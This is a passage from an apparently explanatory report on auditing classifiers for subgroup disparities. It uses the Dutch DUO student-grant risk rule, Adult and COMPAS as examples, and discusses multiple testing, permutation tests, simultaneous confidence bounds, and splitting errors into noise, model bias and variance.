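| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| Typical education | University | Higher professional | Vocational |
| Typical distance from parents | Far | Slightly farther than average | Near |
| Labeled high-risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Estimated non-European background | 10% | 17% | 41% |
| Share of all high-risk students | 4% | 55% | 41% |
| Share of all students with a non-European background | 14% | 51% | 35% |

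The last two rows are calculated from the others and from slightly more precise high-risk rates that the paper gives for held-out students.

Holstege and colleagues estimated migration background from official counts for each of the 160 combinations of education, age and distance. The clustering puts all students with the same combination in the same cluster, so each cluster's estimate is the average of the official percentages for its combinations, weighted by the number of students in each. The estimates are uncertain only because of rounding and because the statistics office did not publish figures for very small groups.

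### Can a cluster stand in for a protected group?

Cluster 3 has the highest share of high-risk labels and the highest share of students with a non-European background, so the clustering was informative about the protected attribute. But the cluster is a poor proxy for the protected group, because most of its members do not have a non-European background and about two-thirds of the students who do are in other clusters. Cluster 2 contains more than half of all high-risk students, yet an auditor would probably overlook it because its share of high-risk labels is slightly below average.

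The official figures let us check how much of the disparity the clusters capture. Students with a non-European background made up 36% of those labeled high-risk, so the rule labeled about 37% of the scored students with this background and about 16% of other scored students, a gap of about 22 points. (The ratio is higher than the official 2.0 partly because many students with a non-European background had no score and are left out here.) If the rule had labeled both groups at the same rate within each cluster, their different spread over the clusters would have produced overall rates of about 27% and 18%, a gap of only 9 or 10 points.

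More than half of the disparity is therefore within clusters, where a method that compares each cluster with everyone else can't detect it. This is probably because the clusters mainly separate types of education, and within most types, students with a non-European background were more likely to live near their parents.

The description of cluster 3 could also mislead an auditor about age. The rule generally gave older students fewer points, but students aged 25 to 50 are over-represented in the cluster, which might suggest that the rule penalised them. Algorithm Audit found that using age had made the disparity smaller, because older students more often have a non-European background.

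The 2019 data are another reason for caution, because the clusters suggested a disparity against students with a non-European background that did not appear across all grant recipients. By then, mostly vocational students received the grant. Across all recipients, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk label. Yet the same method produced two clusters that resembled the 2014 result. The rule labeled 17% of one cluster and 46% of the other high-risk, and an estimated 14% and 36% of their members had a non-European background.

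The two results differ because the clustering left out students the rule had not scored, who made up more than a fifth of the 2019 recipients. Many of them were migrants from outside Europe whose parents' address DUO did not know. Among the students with a score, those with a non-European background were still over-represented, making up 38% of the high-risk group compared with about 30% of the total. An auditor without the official figures would not know that the result depends on whether unscored students are included.

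### Did the method only rediscover the rule?

A skeptic can point out that Holstege and colleagues built the clusters from education, age and distance, the same three inputs that the rule used. Apart from the adjustment, these inputs completely determine a student's label. Anyone with the scoring table can list the high-risk combinations in a few minutes, and the list will be more accurate than the clusters. Vocational students living near their parents often got the label because the rule gave them extra points for both.

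The link to migration background also came from outside the method. Without the official counts, an auditor would have needed to know or guess that these students often have parents from outside Europe. In the Netherlands this might have been a reasonable guess, since 63% of students at the lowest vocational level had a non-European background, compared with 13% at university. Guessing would be harder with an unfamiliar population or a less obvious combination of features.

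Holstege and colleagues see clustering as a starting point for human experts because it shows which people an algorithm treats differently. The experts then have to find out who those people are and whether the difference is justified. Holstege and colleagues do not claim that clustering can replace a comparison of protected groups, and they write that the tool "alone cannot establish prohibited discrimination".

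This more modest claim is reasonable, but the DUO audit is an easy test of it, and the paper has no other real-world results. The tool would be most useful for a model with hundreds of inputs and no readable formula. The audit does not show whether the tool would work on such a model, or what it would find with features that the rule did not use, such as region or type of housing. Others could try harder cases, since the software is free and has a web version for people who can't program.

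### A high-risk label is not an error

The share of students labeled high-risk does not show whether the labels were correct. Any useful risk score gives some clusters more high-risk labels than others. If half of the students in cluster 3 had been misusing the grant, labeling 50% of them high-risk would have been a sign of accuracy.

Calculating an error rate requires true outcomes, and Holstege and colleagues had these for only 3,179 students, whose cases DUO had reviewed by hand. These students are not typical of all grant recipients, because DUO chose most of its checks using the score and its staff's judgement. The label is still relevant to the legal question, since indirect discrimination first requires a disadvantage to a protected group. But it also depends on whether the practice was justified, which can't be determined from the clusters.

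In 2014 and 2017, DUO also checked randomly chosen students. According to Ministerie van OCW, these samples showed that age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify their use. Distance had some predictive value, but only in certain ranges and only for students in higher professional education or at university. So none of the three inputs had proved useful for the vocational students who dominate cluster 3. The samples were too small to show whether students with a migration background misused the grant more or less often than others.

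Algorithm Audit found that in 2014, students with a non-European background were 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to have a home visit that found no misuse. This is the closest thing to a comparison of false positive rates, but it is based on all students in each group rather than only those who were using the grant properly. It also reflects the decisions of DUO's staff, not just the rule.

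### The larger disparity came after the algorithm

DUO's staff chose by hand from the scored lists which students to check. In 2014, they chose 2,810, or 1.1% of all recipients. Students with a non-European background made up 22% of recipients, 36% of those with a high-risk label and 63% of those the staff chose. These students were 6.2 times as likely to be chosen as students of Dutch origin, a far wider gap than the rule alone had produced.

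The difference remained when Algorithm Audit compared students with similar scores. Staff were 5.5 times as likely to choose a student with a non-European background as one of Dutch origin among students labeled high-risk, and 1.8 times as likely among those labeled low-risk. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual employees were prejudiced. It suggests that the cause may have been the staff's instructions, which, for example, excluded student houses from home visits and treated registration at a relative's address as a reason to visit.

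Clustering on education, age and distance could have found only part of this disparity, because the staff also considered other facts. An auditor would have needed data on housing and family registration, and would have needed to use the staff's choices as the metric instead of the rule's labels.

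## How can a real disparity be told from a chance finding?

A search through many subgroups nearly always turns up a wide gap somewhere, even if the classifier treats every protected group alike. Suppose an auditor divides people into ten clusters, each with 20 women and 20 men, and the true error rate is 20% for everyone. The measured gap in any one cluster then has a standard error of

√(0.2 × 0.8/20 + 0.2 × 0.8/20) = 0.126

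or about 13 percentage points. In a cluster that the auditor chose in advance, a gap of 23 points would be fairly unusual, with a p-value of 0.07. But the widest of the ten gaps is typically about 23 points, because half of all such audits would produce at least one gap that wide. With 100 clusters of the same size, the widest gap is typically about 34 points. A cluster like this is a spurious subgroup, meaning that its disparity comes from chance and the search itself and vanishes on new data.

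### Why the worst subgroup looks worse than it is

An ordinary significance test gives the probability that chance would produce a gap this wide in a single subgroup chosen before anyone saw the data. After a search, the auditor needs the probability that chance would produce such a gap in at least one of the subgroups searched. In the example, the first probability is 7% and the second is 50%. An auditor who tests each of the ten clusters at the usual 5% level will get at least one false alarm in 40% of audits.

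Searching also exaggerates disparities that are real. Suppose the true gap is 10 points in all ten clusters, with error rates of 25% for women and 15% for men. The widest measured gap will be about 29 points on average, because the auditor picks the cluster where chance widened the gap most. On new data, the same cluster would show a gap of about 10 points. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes the same "winner's curse" in clinical trials, where researchers search for patients whom a treatment harms. An ordinary confidence interval for the selected patients contains the true effect less often than it should.

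Summaries across many groups have a similar problem. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common ones exaggerate how much a model's performance varies between groups, especially when some groups are small. Dropping the small groups reduces the exaggeration, but it may also drop the people an audit most needs to check. For the variance, there is a simple correction, which the *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) traces to a 1954 paper by the statistician William Cochran:

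true variance ≈ measured variance − average squared standard error

The same formula works for local gaps. In the ten clusters, the squared standard error is 160. If the measured gaps had a variance of 400, the true gaps would have a variance of about 240, or a standard deviation of about 15 points. The correction estimates how much the true gaps vary, but it can't identify the clusters responsible.

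### Testing on data the search never used

The most general remedy is to search for a disparity in one part of the data and test it on the rest. Chance errors in the held-out data are independent of those that influenced the search, so an ordinary significance test is valid and the search does not exaggerate the measured gap.

Holstege and colleagues used this remedy in their simulations of HBAC, and false differences between clusters disappeared on held-out data. They simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 people in five groups, and used a random number to represent each person's error. The groups differed in their features but not in their average error. When the researchers gave the groups different average errors, the differences appeared in both parts of the data but were slightly harder to detect in the held-out part.

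HBAC uses the metric only to decide which cluster to split, so most of the false differences probably came from picking the most extreme cluster afterwards. An auditor who runs plain k-means and reports the worst cluster would have the same problem.

Holstege and colleagues add that the held-out data must not be used to choose settings, such as the minimum cluster size. If an auditor gets a disappointing result, changes the number of clusters and tries again on the same held-out data, that data has become part of the search.

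### What each correction costs

Holding data back leaves fewer people for both the search and the test. The main alternative is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. In simulations by Holstege and colleagues, testing several clusters without the correction gave false alarms much more often than the intended 5%, even on held-out data. The correction kept the rate within 5% but made the test miss more true differences.

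An invented example shows the size of these drawbacks. In one subgroup, the true error rate is 30% for one protected group and 10% for the other, a gap of 20 points. In every other subgroup, the true error rate is 20% for both groups. Each subgroup has 100 members of each protected group, and the subgroups don't overlap.

| Test at the 5% level | Finds the gap among 10 subgroups | Finds the gap among 105 subgroups | False alarm if no gap exists |
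|---|---|---|---|
| All data, no correction | 95% | 95% | 40% with 10 subgroups, over 99% with 105 |
| All data, Bonferroni correction | 80% | 56% | 5% |
| Half the data to find the worst subgroup, half to test it | 53% | 30% | 5% |

Splitting the data does worst here because the true gap must be the widest in the first half of the data, which happens 73% of the time with ten subgroups, and must then pass the test in the second half. An auditor can improve the odds by testing several subgroups in the second half and correcting only for those.

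If the list of subgroups is short and fixed in advance, it is therefore better to test them all on the full data with a Bonferroni correction. The gap among managers in Adult came from such a list, the 105 one-feature splits. With 16,383 candidates, the number of sets of occupations in Adult, a corrected test would detect the 20-point gap only 15% of the time. The correction can't be applied if an algorithm such as LOGAN uses individual errors to form its clusters, because no one knows how many possible clusters to correct for.

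The correction must also cover everything the auditor tried. Testing ten clusters for both false negatives and false positives makes 20 comparisons, and trying four values of λ could add many more.

### Repeating the search on shuffled data

A permutation test can account for the search without holding any data back. For false negative rates, it works like this:

1. Keep only the truly positive people, run the search and record the widest local gap.
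2. Shuffle the protected-group labels among these people, leaving their features and errors unchanged.
3. Run the whole search again on the shuffled data and record the widest gap.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 999 shuffled results.
5. The p-value is the share of all 1,000 results, including the real one, that are at least as wide as the real gap.

In the example with ten clusters and no true disparity, about half of the searches on shuffled data would find a gap of 23 points or more, so a 23-point gap in the original data would get a p-value near 0.5. Conditional Bias Scan uses a permutation test for the same reason.

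Shuffling is often less strict than Bonferroni because many subgroups overlap. "Managers" and "managers over 40" share most of their members, so their gaps tend to rise and fall together. Bonferroni treats them as two separate chances of a false alarm, whereas the shuffled searches reproduce the overlap. The main drawback is time, since a thousand ten-minute searches take about a week. The test also doesn't correct the size of the gap, so an auditor who needs a reliable estimate still has to measure it on new data.

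The shuffle must break only the link the auditor wants to test. If few engineers are women, the measured gap among engineers is very uncertain. Shuffling gender labels across all occupations would give engineering more women, so the shuffled gaps there would vary too little and the real gap would look more unusual than it is. Shuffling within each occupation avoids this problem because it keeps the number of women in each one fixed.

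*KAISEN* (2026), a procedure for auditing models that predict patients' risks, shuffles labels only among patients with the same true outcome. It does not test groups below a minimum size. Instead, it estimates how likely a test would have been to detect a disparity of a given size, and it warns that a weak test's failure to find a disparity is not evidence that none exists.

Holstege and colleagues found that some questions require shuffling the true outcomes instead. They trained a classifier on outcomes unrelated to people's features, then compared its average prediction across clusters. Ordinary tests often found differences, even on held-out data, because a classifier trained on noise still gives different predictions to people with different features. These differences are real, but they don't show that the classifier has learned anything about the clusters. Shuffling the outcomes many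 times shows how large such differences would be if outcomes were unrelated to features. When the researchers compared accuracy instead of predictions, the ordinary test had little of this problem.

### Bounds that hold for every subgroup at once

Some auditors want to know how large a disparity could be, as well as whether it exists. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) developed confidence bounds that hold for all subgroups in a collection at once, so an auditor can look at all the results, pick the worst subgroup and still trust its bound.

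They define a subgroup's disparity as its error rate minus a target, such as the average for the population. To find the bounds, they use the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing people at random from the existing data, with repeats. For each new sample, they calculate how far every subgroup's disparity moved from its original value, scale this by the subgroup's size and record the largest movement. The 95th percentile of these largest movements determines a constant c. With the settings they recommend, and for subgroups above a minimum share of the data, the bound is

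lower bound = measured disparity − c / √(number of people in the subgroup)

The amount subtracted is larger than for a single subgroup because c allows for the largest chance fluctuation across the whole collection. If the subgroups have simple shapes, the collection can be infinite, as with all possible age ranges.

These bounds need a lot of data. In one simulation, Cherian and Candès tried to certify every range of a feature in which a model's average squared error was truly below 0.5. They could certify 15% of these ranges with 100 people and 74% with 1,600. The bounds were meant to all hold at once in 90% of runs, but they did so in 84% of runs with 100 people and 88% with 1,600.

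Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, replace the bootstrap with a calculation that needs no resampling. To judge whether the true disparity could be 5 points, for example, they weight the people in the sample as evenly as possible while making the weighted disparity exactly 5 points. If the weights are still very uneven, 5 points is implausible. The chi-squared distribution gives the cut-off.

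The new method can be much faster than the bootstrap. For 2,000 simulated audits with 4,000 people and five subgroups, the bootstrap took 41 minutes, the new method 6 minutes, and a simplified version about a second. With ten subgroups and 400 people, however, the full method was slower than the bootstrap.

Tang and colleagues also report that their 95% confidence regions are more accurate than the bootstrap's. With two subgroups and 8,000 people, their regions contained the true disparities 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the bootstrap's. Cherian and Candès prove that the bootstrap's shortfall should shrink as the samples grow, but it did not, so it may come from how the comparison was set up. Combining an upper and a lower bound that each have a 5% error rate would produce the same 90% rate.

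Tang and colleagues issue a "certificate of fairness" whenever their test fails to find a disparity, so almost any classifier would qualify if the sample were small enough. Cherian and Candès certify a subgroup only if the data rule out a disparity above a stated limit, so an auditor with too little data can't certify anything.

### Allowing a few false flags

Bonferroni and simultaneous bounds both limit the chance of even one mistake. This makes sense for a certificate, but it is very strict for an auditor listing subgroups to investigate. Cherian and Candès suggest instead limiting the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged subgroups that should not have been flagged.

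The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1 × 5%/m, the second with 2 × 5%/m and so on, where m is the number of subgroups. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is below its limit and flags every subgroup up to and including that one.

| Subgroup | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
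|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.012 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.035 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| E | 0.300 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

In this invented example, Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first four subgroups and Bonferroni flags only A. For local disparities, an auditor can use the p-values of the gaps between two protected groups inside each cluster.

Cherian and Candès applied the procedure to COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, for subgroups defined by race, sex and age. They looked for false positive rates more than 5 percentage points above average and allowed a false discovery rate of 10%. The procedure flagged nearly every subgroup of defendants under 25, so high false positive rates affect young defendants generally, not only those who are Black. In tests on Californian income data, the actual false discovery rate was well below the permitted 10%.

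The guarantee applies to subgroups fixed before the test. For subgroups found by a search, Cherian and Candès recommend splitting the data, finding candidates in one part (with a decision tree, for example) and using the other part to decide which to flag. Slice Finder, an older search tool, instead tests subgroups during the search, using a method called alpha-investing. The method starts with a set amount of error probability, uses some on each test and regains some with each discovery. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which mentions Slice Finder among many such tools, argues that using outcomes to propose a subgroup must be kept separate from validating it.

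### How large a disparity matters?

With enough data, even trivial disparities become statistically significant. In the DUO audit, Holstege and colleagues tested their clusters on 42,920 held-out students. The rule labeled 18.9% of the largest cluster high-risk, compared with 20.8% of the other students. This 2-point difference had a p-value of about two in a million, but it is hard to call it a serious disadvantage.

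Slice Finder treats a subgroup as a problem only if its effect is above a minimum size and statistically significant, and no simpler description of the subgroup meets both conditions (*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, 2018).

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, test whether a disparity exceeds a minimum size, or tolerance, that the auditor sets in advance. Among people labeled high-risk in COMPAS, Black people were more likely to reoffend than white people. The strict version of the test puts this difference at 2.5 points or more with 90% confidence, which is a violation if the tolerance is 1 point but not if it is 3 points. Cherian and Candès obtained a lower bound of 1.9 points. Tang and colleagues call their bound stronger, but the two analyses used different numbers of defendants (2,174 and 2,525), so the method may not be the only reason.

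The same paper offers a more sensitive test for early warnings. In simulations, the researchers divided 1,000 people into 26 groups of about 38 and used Benjamini–Hochberg to correct for the number of groups. When every group's disparity was exactly at the tolerance, the strict test gave at least one false flag in 5% of audits and the sensitive test did so in 90%. Even with no disparity, the sensitive test gave a false flag in 30% of audits. The next table shows how much the sensitive test improves detection when every group exceeds the tolerance, with the excess measured in standard deviations of the metric.

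| Excess over the tolerance | Groups found by the strict test | Groups found by the sensitive test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1% | 16% |
| 0.20 | 12% | 46% |
| 0.35 | 62% | 79% |
| 0.50 | 91% | 95% |

Part of the sensitive test's score comes from comparing two random halves of the same group. The halves have the same true average whatever the group's disparity, so this comparison can add only random alarms. An auditor willing to accept more false flags could probably do at least as well by running the strict test at a looser level, such as 20%, and then checking the flagged groups on new data.

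### FairTree's running sum

FairTree, which Debelak demonstrated on Adult, tests whether a model's errors change with a feature such as age. Its fluctuation test uses a running sum to cover every possible age cutoff at once. Comparing people above and below each cutoff separately would require a correction for dozens of tests.

It puts people in order of age and calculates each person's error, the prediction minus the true value. It subtracts the average error from each one, then adds up the results from the youngest person to the oldest. If errors have nothing to do with age, the sum wanders around zero. If predictions are too high for young people and too low for older ones, the sum climbs steadily, peaks at the age where the errors change, and falls back to zero. The test statistic is the sum's greatest distance from zero, adjusted for sample size:

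S = max |running sum| / (σ√n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors and n is the number of people. A value above 1.358 is significant at the 5% level.

For example, suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and average +0.2 in the younger half of the sample and −0.2 in the older half. With 100 people, the sum reaches about 50 × 0.2 = 10 at the midpoint, so S is about 10/10 = 1 and the pattern is usually not significant. With 400 people, the sum reaches about 200 × 0.2 = 40, so S is about 40/20 = 2, well above the limit.

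A feature such as occupation has no natural order, so FairTree uses half of the data to rank the feature's categories by average error and the other half to run the test. This is another use of sample splitting. A second running sum, of squared errors, detects groups whose predictions are more scattered but not too high or too low on average.

FairTree tests every feature this way, applies a Bonferroni correction and splits the data on the feature with the lowest p-value. It repeats this in each part until no feature is significant or the parts become too small. It doesn't look specifically for gaps between protected groups, but it can find one between men and women if sex is among the features. For example, if it splits the data first by occupation and then splits the managers by sex, it has found a local disparity.

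### FairTree against SliceLine

Debelak compared FairTree with SliceLine, a rule search that looks for subgroups with high average error. According to *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), SliceLine scores every subgroup defined by one feature value, then those defined by two, and so on. It drops any subgroup that is too small, along with everything inside it. A setting, α, sets the relative weight of error and size in the score. SliceLine ranks subgroups but does not test whether their high error could be due to chance.

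Each simulated dataset had five yes-or-no features, of which at most one affected the errors. The table shows how often each method reported a disparity in 1,000 datasets. In the last column, half of the people had errors that were 0.2 higher on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| | No effect, 100 people | No effect, 500 people | Real effect, 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairTree, fluctuation test | 2% | 3% | 94% |
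| FairTree, permutation test | 4% | 4% | 9% |
| SliceLine, sensitive setting (α = 0.9) | 94% | 26% | 34% |
| SliceLine, default setting (α = 0.6) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

SliceLine's scoring formula explains the results in both of its rows. To get a positive score at the default setting, a subgroup containing half of the people must have an average error 67% above the overall average. None of the simulated effects was nearly that large. At the sensitive setting, an excess of 11% is enough. By a rough calculation, with 100 people, chance alone produces an excess that large for nearly half of all features, so with five features a false alarm is almost certain. With 1,000 people, the false-alarm rate fell to 3%. The right setting therefore depends on the sample size, and Debelak points out that it also depends on the size of the effect, which an auditor doesn't know in advance.

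The fluctuation test has an advantage in the last column because the simulated effect was a shift in the average error, which is what its running sum measures. The other methods used squared errors, which respond less to such a shift. In another set of simulations, one group's predictions were more scattered but no higher or lower on average. SliceLine's sensitive setting detected this in 99% of datasets, the permutation test in 94% and the fluctuation test in 86%. With 500 people and no effect, SliceLine's false-alarm rate in that set was only 5%.

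Even the best method often misses disparities in small groups. With an effect of 0.25 and 500 people in total, the fluctuation test found the disparity 91% of the time when the affected group had 100 members, but only 32% when it had 50.

### A real disparity with the wrong name

A test can correctly detect a disparity but misidentify whom it affects. In one of Debelak's simulations, a program grades essays and gives scores that are too low on one topic. It treats boys and girls the same within each topic, but 70% of boys write about topic A and 70% of girls write about topic B. With 600 essays, the fluctuation test detected a disparity in every dataset but identified the topic as the cause in only 66% of them. Two slower or less sensitive methods, the permutation test and SliceLine, detected a disparity in only about half of the datasets, but when they did, they identified the right feature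 more often (87% and 85% of the time, respectively).

The overall gap between boys and girls in this example is real, but it is a composition effect. The way FairTree splits the data may have contributed to the mistakes. Topic has three categories, so FairTree uses half of the essays to rank them and only the other half to test the effect. Gender has two categories and needs no ranking, so its test can use all the essays. An auditor can guard against this error by checking whether a gap between boys and girls remains within each topic.

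### Disparities that change with retraining

Held-out data can confirm that a disparity is real for one trained classifier, but it can't show whether the disparity would remain after retraining on a slightly different sample of people.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied this by training many models of the same kind. They divided each dataset into training and test data, drew 101 random samples from the training data and trained a model on each. They then compared the models' predictions for the same test cases and repeated the whole procedure for ten different divisions of the data. For each person, they calculated the probability that two of the models agree:

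self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

B is the number of models, B₀ is the number that give a negative label, and B₁ is the number that give a positive label. If all 101 models agree, self-consistency is 1. If 91 give one label and ten give the other, it is 0.82. If they split 51 to 50, it is about 0.5, and the person's label depends almost entirely on which model the organisation uses.

With random forests on the COMPAS data, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. Error rates for the same protected group varied widely between individual models. But when Cooper and colleagues averaged over many models, most gaps between groups were small. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the average gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants was 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points across ten splits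 of the data. They conclude that many reported disparities on standard datasets come from testing only a few models.

Adult was one of two exceptions. The gap in false negative rates between the sexes averaged 6.3 points, with a standard deviation of only 0.3. But Cooper and colleagues report false negative rates of 11.6% for men and 5.3% for women, whereas Chen and colleagues found 38.8% and 44.8%. The two sets of figures would be consistent if Cooper and colleagues divided the number of missed high earners by everyone in the group, including low earners. Chen and colleagues' rates would then be about 12% for men and 5% for women.

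If this is what happened, the stable gap in Adult is there mostly because more men are high earners. Dividing by everyone would also make the other error rates smaller, and usually the gaps between them. That would weaken the conclusion that most datasets are close to fair. The findings on self-consistency wouldn't change, because they don't depend on the true outcomes.

Whether an auditor needs to retrain the model depends on the purpose of the audit. If a company uses one fixed classifier, a disparity confirmed on held-out data affects real applicants even if another training run might have treated them better. If the company retrains the classifier every month, or if a researcher wants to make a claim about random forests in general, one model is not enough. The auditor can keep the subgroup fixed, retrain the model on many random samples of the training data and measure the local disparity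 on the same held-out people each time. A gap that averages 15 points and rarely falls below 10 is a stable feature of the training process, while one that ranges from −10 to 20 points depends largely on chance.

### Does the search find the same subgroup again?

The subgroup that a test identifies can also change from one sample to the next. In Debelak's simulations with five features and only 100 people, the fluctuation test rarely detected an effect of 0.2. When it did, it identified the right feature 81% of the time. For an effect of 0.1, it was right only 38% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With 500 people, it was right over 99% of the time for the larger effect and 89% for the smaller one.

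The boundaries of a subgroup depend on how the auditor prepares the data. In the demonstration on Adult, Debelak added an artificial error to the predictions for everyone under 25. When age was divided into ten-year bands, FairTree placed the change at 35, because one of the bands mixed affected and unaffected people. SliceLine missed the artificial errors in the banded data and picked out men instead.

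The DUO audit allows a comparison between 2014 and 2019, although the rules on who could get the grant changed between those years. The 2019 cluster with the most high-risk labels resembled its 2014 counterpart in education and distance from parents. However, its members were relatively young, while students aged 25 to 50 were over-represented in the 2014 cluster. An auditor with only the 2014 data could safely have described the cluster by education and distance from parents, but not by age.

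Auditors rarely have a second dataset, but they can repeat the search on many random samples of the one they have and count how many people each pair of results has in common. The results will often differ even when the disparity is real. In the invented case with a true gap of 20 points in one of ten subgroups, that subgroup would rank worst in both of two separate halves of the data only 53% of the time, and with 105 subgroups, only 16% of the time. If several subgroups have similar true gaps, which one comes out worst is largely luck, even though all the gaps are real. Reporting every subgroup that ranks among the worst in most of the searches is then more informative than singling out one.

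## Why are errors more unequal in some subgroups than in others?

A local disparity that also appears in new data can have several causes. The training data may include too few women managers, the classifier may be too simple to model their pay, or the data may lack the features that distinguish high earners from low earners. Chen and colleagues give a formula that splits a gap into parts roughly matching these causes. Differences in base rates and label quality also affect the gap, but the formula does not show them separately.

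### Noise, model bias and variance

Chen and colleagues imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size. For people with a given set of features, the optimal prediction is the label that most of them truly have. The main prediction is the label that most of the trained models give them. An error then has three possible sources:

- Noise is the error that remains even with the optimal prediction, because people with the same features have different outcomes.
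- Model bias is the error that arises where the main prediction differs from the optimal one.
- Variance is the error that arises where individual models differ from the main prediction.

With N, B and V for the averages of these three terms in each protected group, the gap between the groups' expected error rates is

|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

For false negative rates, the averages cover only people whose true label is positive. The formula applies within a cluster as well as to the whole population.

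Suppose 30% of the women with a certain set of features are high earners. The optimal prediction for all of them is "low", so even the best classifier misses that 30%. Those misses are noise. Suppose instead that 70% of the women with another set of features are high earners. If most trained models predict "low" for them, the misses come from model bias. If most predict "high" but one model in five predicts "low", the misses come from variance.

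The differences can offset each other, as in Kitagawa's formula. A cluster may have a small gap in error between women and men only because women's outcomes are noisier while men's predictions vary more from one training sample to the next.

The parts are also harder to separate than they appear in the formula. For yes-or-no predictions, the weights on the noise and variance terms depend on the trained models. In the example where 70% are high earners and four out of five models predict "high", noise is 30% and variance is 20%, but the total error rate is 38%, not 50%, because the models that depart from the optimal prediction are sometimes right by accident. Changing the model can therefore change the noise term even when the data stay the same.

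### When no model can close the gap

Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise terms differ between two groups, no model can eliminate the expected gap without new information or added error. For example, suppose the best possible classifier misses 30% of high-earning women and 20% of high-earning men. Missing more men would equalise the rates but add errors. Labelling more borderline women as high earners would also equalise them, but most women just below the cut-off are low earners, so this would create more errors than it removes. Only a new feature could reduce the gap without adding error.

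Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, estimate the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach at each permitted level of disparity in error rates. On Adult and COMPAS, the best existing methods for reducing disparities came close to that limit. They trained and tested the classifiers on the same people to remove sampling error, so the result leaves out variance. It still suggests that a better algorithm would gain little on these two datasets.

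Wang and colleagues then deliberately erased data from the Adult dataset. They erased each feature with a probability of 10% for men and 10%, 50% or 70% for women, and filled the blanks with the feature's most common value. The more they erased for women, the lower the best achievable accuracy became at a given level of disparity. Uneven records are therefore one reason a disparity may concentrate in a subgroup. If an employer keeps sparse records on part-time staff, and most part-time staff in one department are women, we should expect more noise in the data on women in that department.

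### Why noise is the hardest part to measure

Variance is fairly easy to estimate by retraining the model on many random samples, as Cooper and colleagues did to measure self-consistency.

Measuring noise directly would require many people with identical features, to see how often their outcomes differ. With 105 features, hardly anyone has an exact match, so every practical method relies on assumptions, such as that people with similar features have similar chances of being high earners. Without such assumptions, nothing guarantees how quickly an estimate approaches the truth as the sample grows. Model bias is hard to measure for the same reason, since it is defined relative to the optimal prediction, which is unknown. An auditor can still compare two types of model on the same data, although the weights described above complicate this for yes-or-no predictions.

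Chen and colleagues used three methods to put limits on the noise in Adult:

| Method | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | at most 29% | at most 13% |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.1% to 4.0% | 0.1% to 2.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 10% to 19% | 4% to 7% |

The first two methods measure how far apart high and low earners are in feature space. The third checks how often a person's label differs from those of the five most similar people. All three give higher upper limits on noise for men, and Chen and colleagues conclude that it may contribute substantially to the disparity.

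But the methods contradict each other, because the Bhattacharyya method gives a noise level for men of at most 4% and nearest neighbours gives at least 10%. The Mahalanobis limit for women isn't useful either, because a classifier that labeled every woman a low earner would be wrong about only 10% of them.

These estimates also combine both kinds of error, and the classifier makes more errors overall about men. The estimates therefore can't explain why it misses a larger share of high-earning women. Explaining that would require an estimate of noise among high earners only, which Chen and colleagues do not give.

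### What learning curves show

A learning curve plots a model's error rate against the number of training cases. It gives a more practical way to separate variance from the rest, because variance shrinks as the training set grows and noise does not. Chen and colleagues fit a curve of this form to each protected group's error rate:

error rate = α · n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training cases, α and β describe how much error more data can remove and how fast, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If β is 0.5, for instance, going from 1,000 to 10,000 cases removes about two-thirds of the removable error. We can forecast the gap by subtracting one group's curve from the other's.

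For the Adult dataset, random forests were trained on samples of different sizes, with at least 20% of the data kept for testing and results averaged over 50 trials. The gap in false negative rates between women and men fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 cases. It was 6.0 points with the full training set and was projected to level off near 4 points with unlimited data. The gap in false positive rates was 7.8 points and was projected to be about 8 with unlimited data, so collecting more data seems unlikely to reduce it.

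If these projections are right, about a third of the false negative gap comes from limited data, and almost none of the false positive gap does. But the projections are uncertain. The margin of error on the 6.0 points is larger than the gap itself, and δ is the hardest part of the curve to estimate because removable error makes up most of the error at ordinary sample sizes. In a simulation where Chen and colleagues knew the true noise, curves fitted to smaller samples often extrapolated poorly.

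A third dataset shows how far such a fit can go wrong. Chen and colleagues used the text of 13,244 book reviews from the website Goodreads to predict each review's rating, from 1 to 5. The average squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men, who wrote 82% of the books reviewed. The fitted curves levelled off at 0.0013 and 0.0011, which implies that the gap would nearly vanish with enough data. These values are hard to believe, because they would mean that a review's words determine its rating almost perfectly, yet readers use the same words for three and four stars. The finding that more data would narrow the gap is more credible than the values themselves, since adding reviews of women's books did sharply reduce the error for those books.

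Even a perfect estimate of δ would not separate noise from model bias. If a model is too simple, its bias stays in δ along with the noise, however much data it is trained on. A gap can also widen while both groups' error rates fall, if the lower rate falls faster.

### An untested explanation for managers

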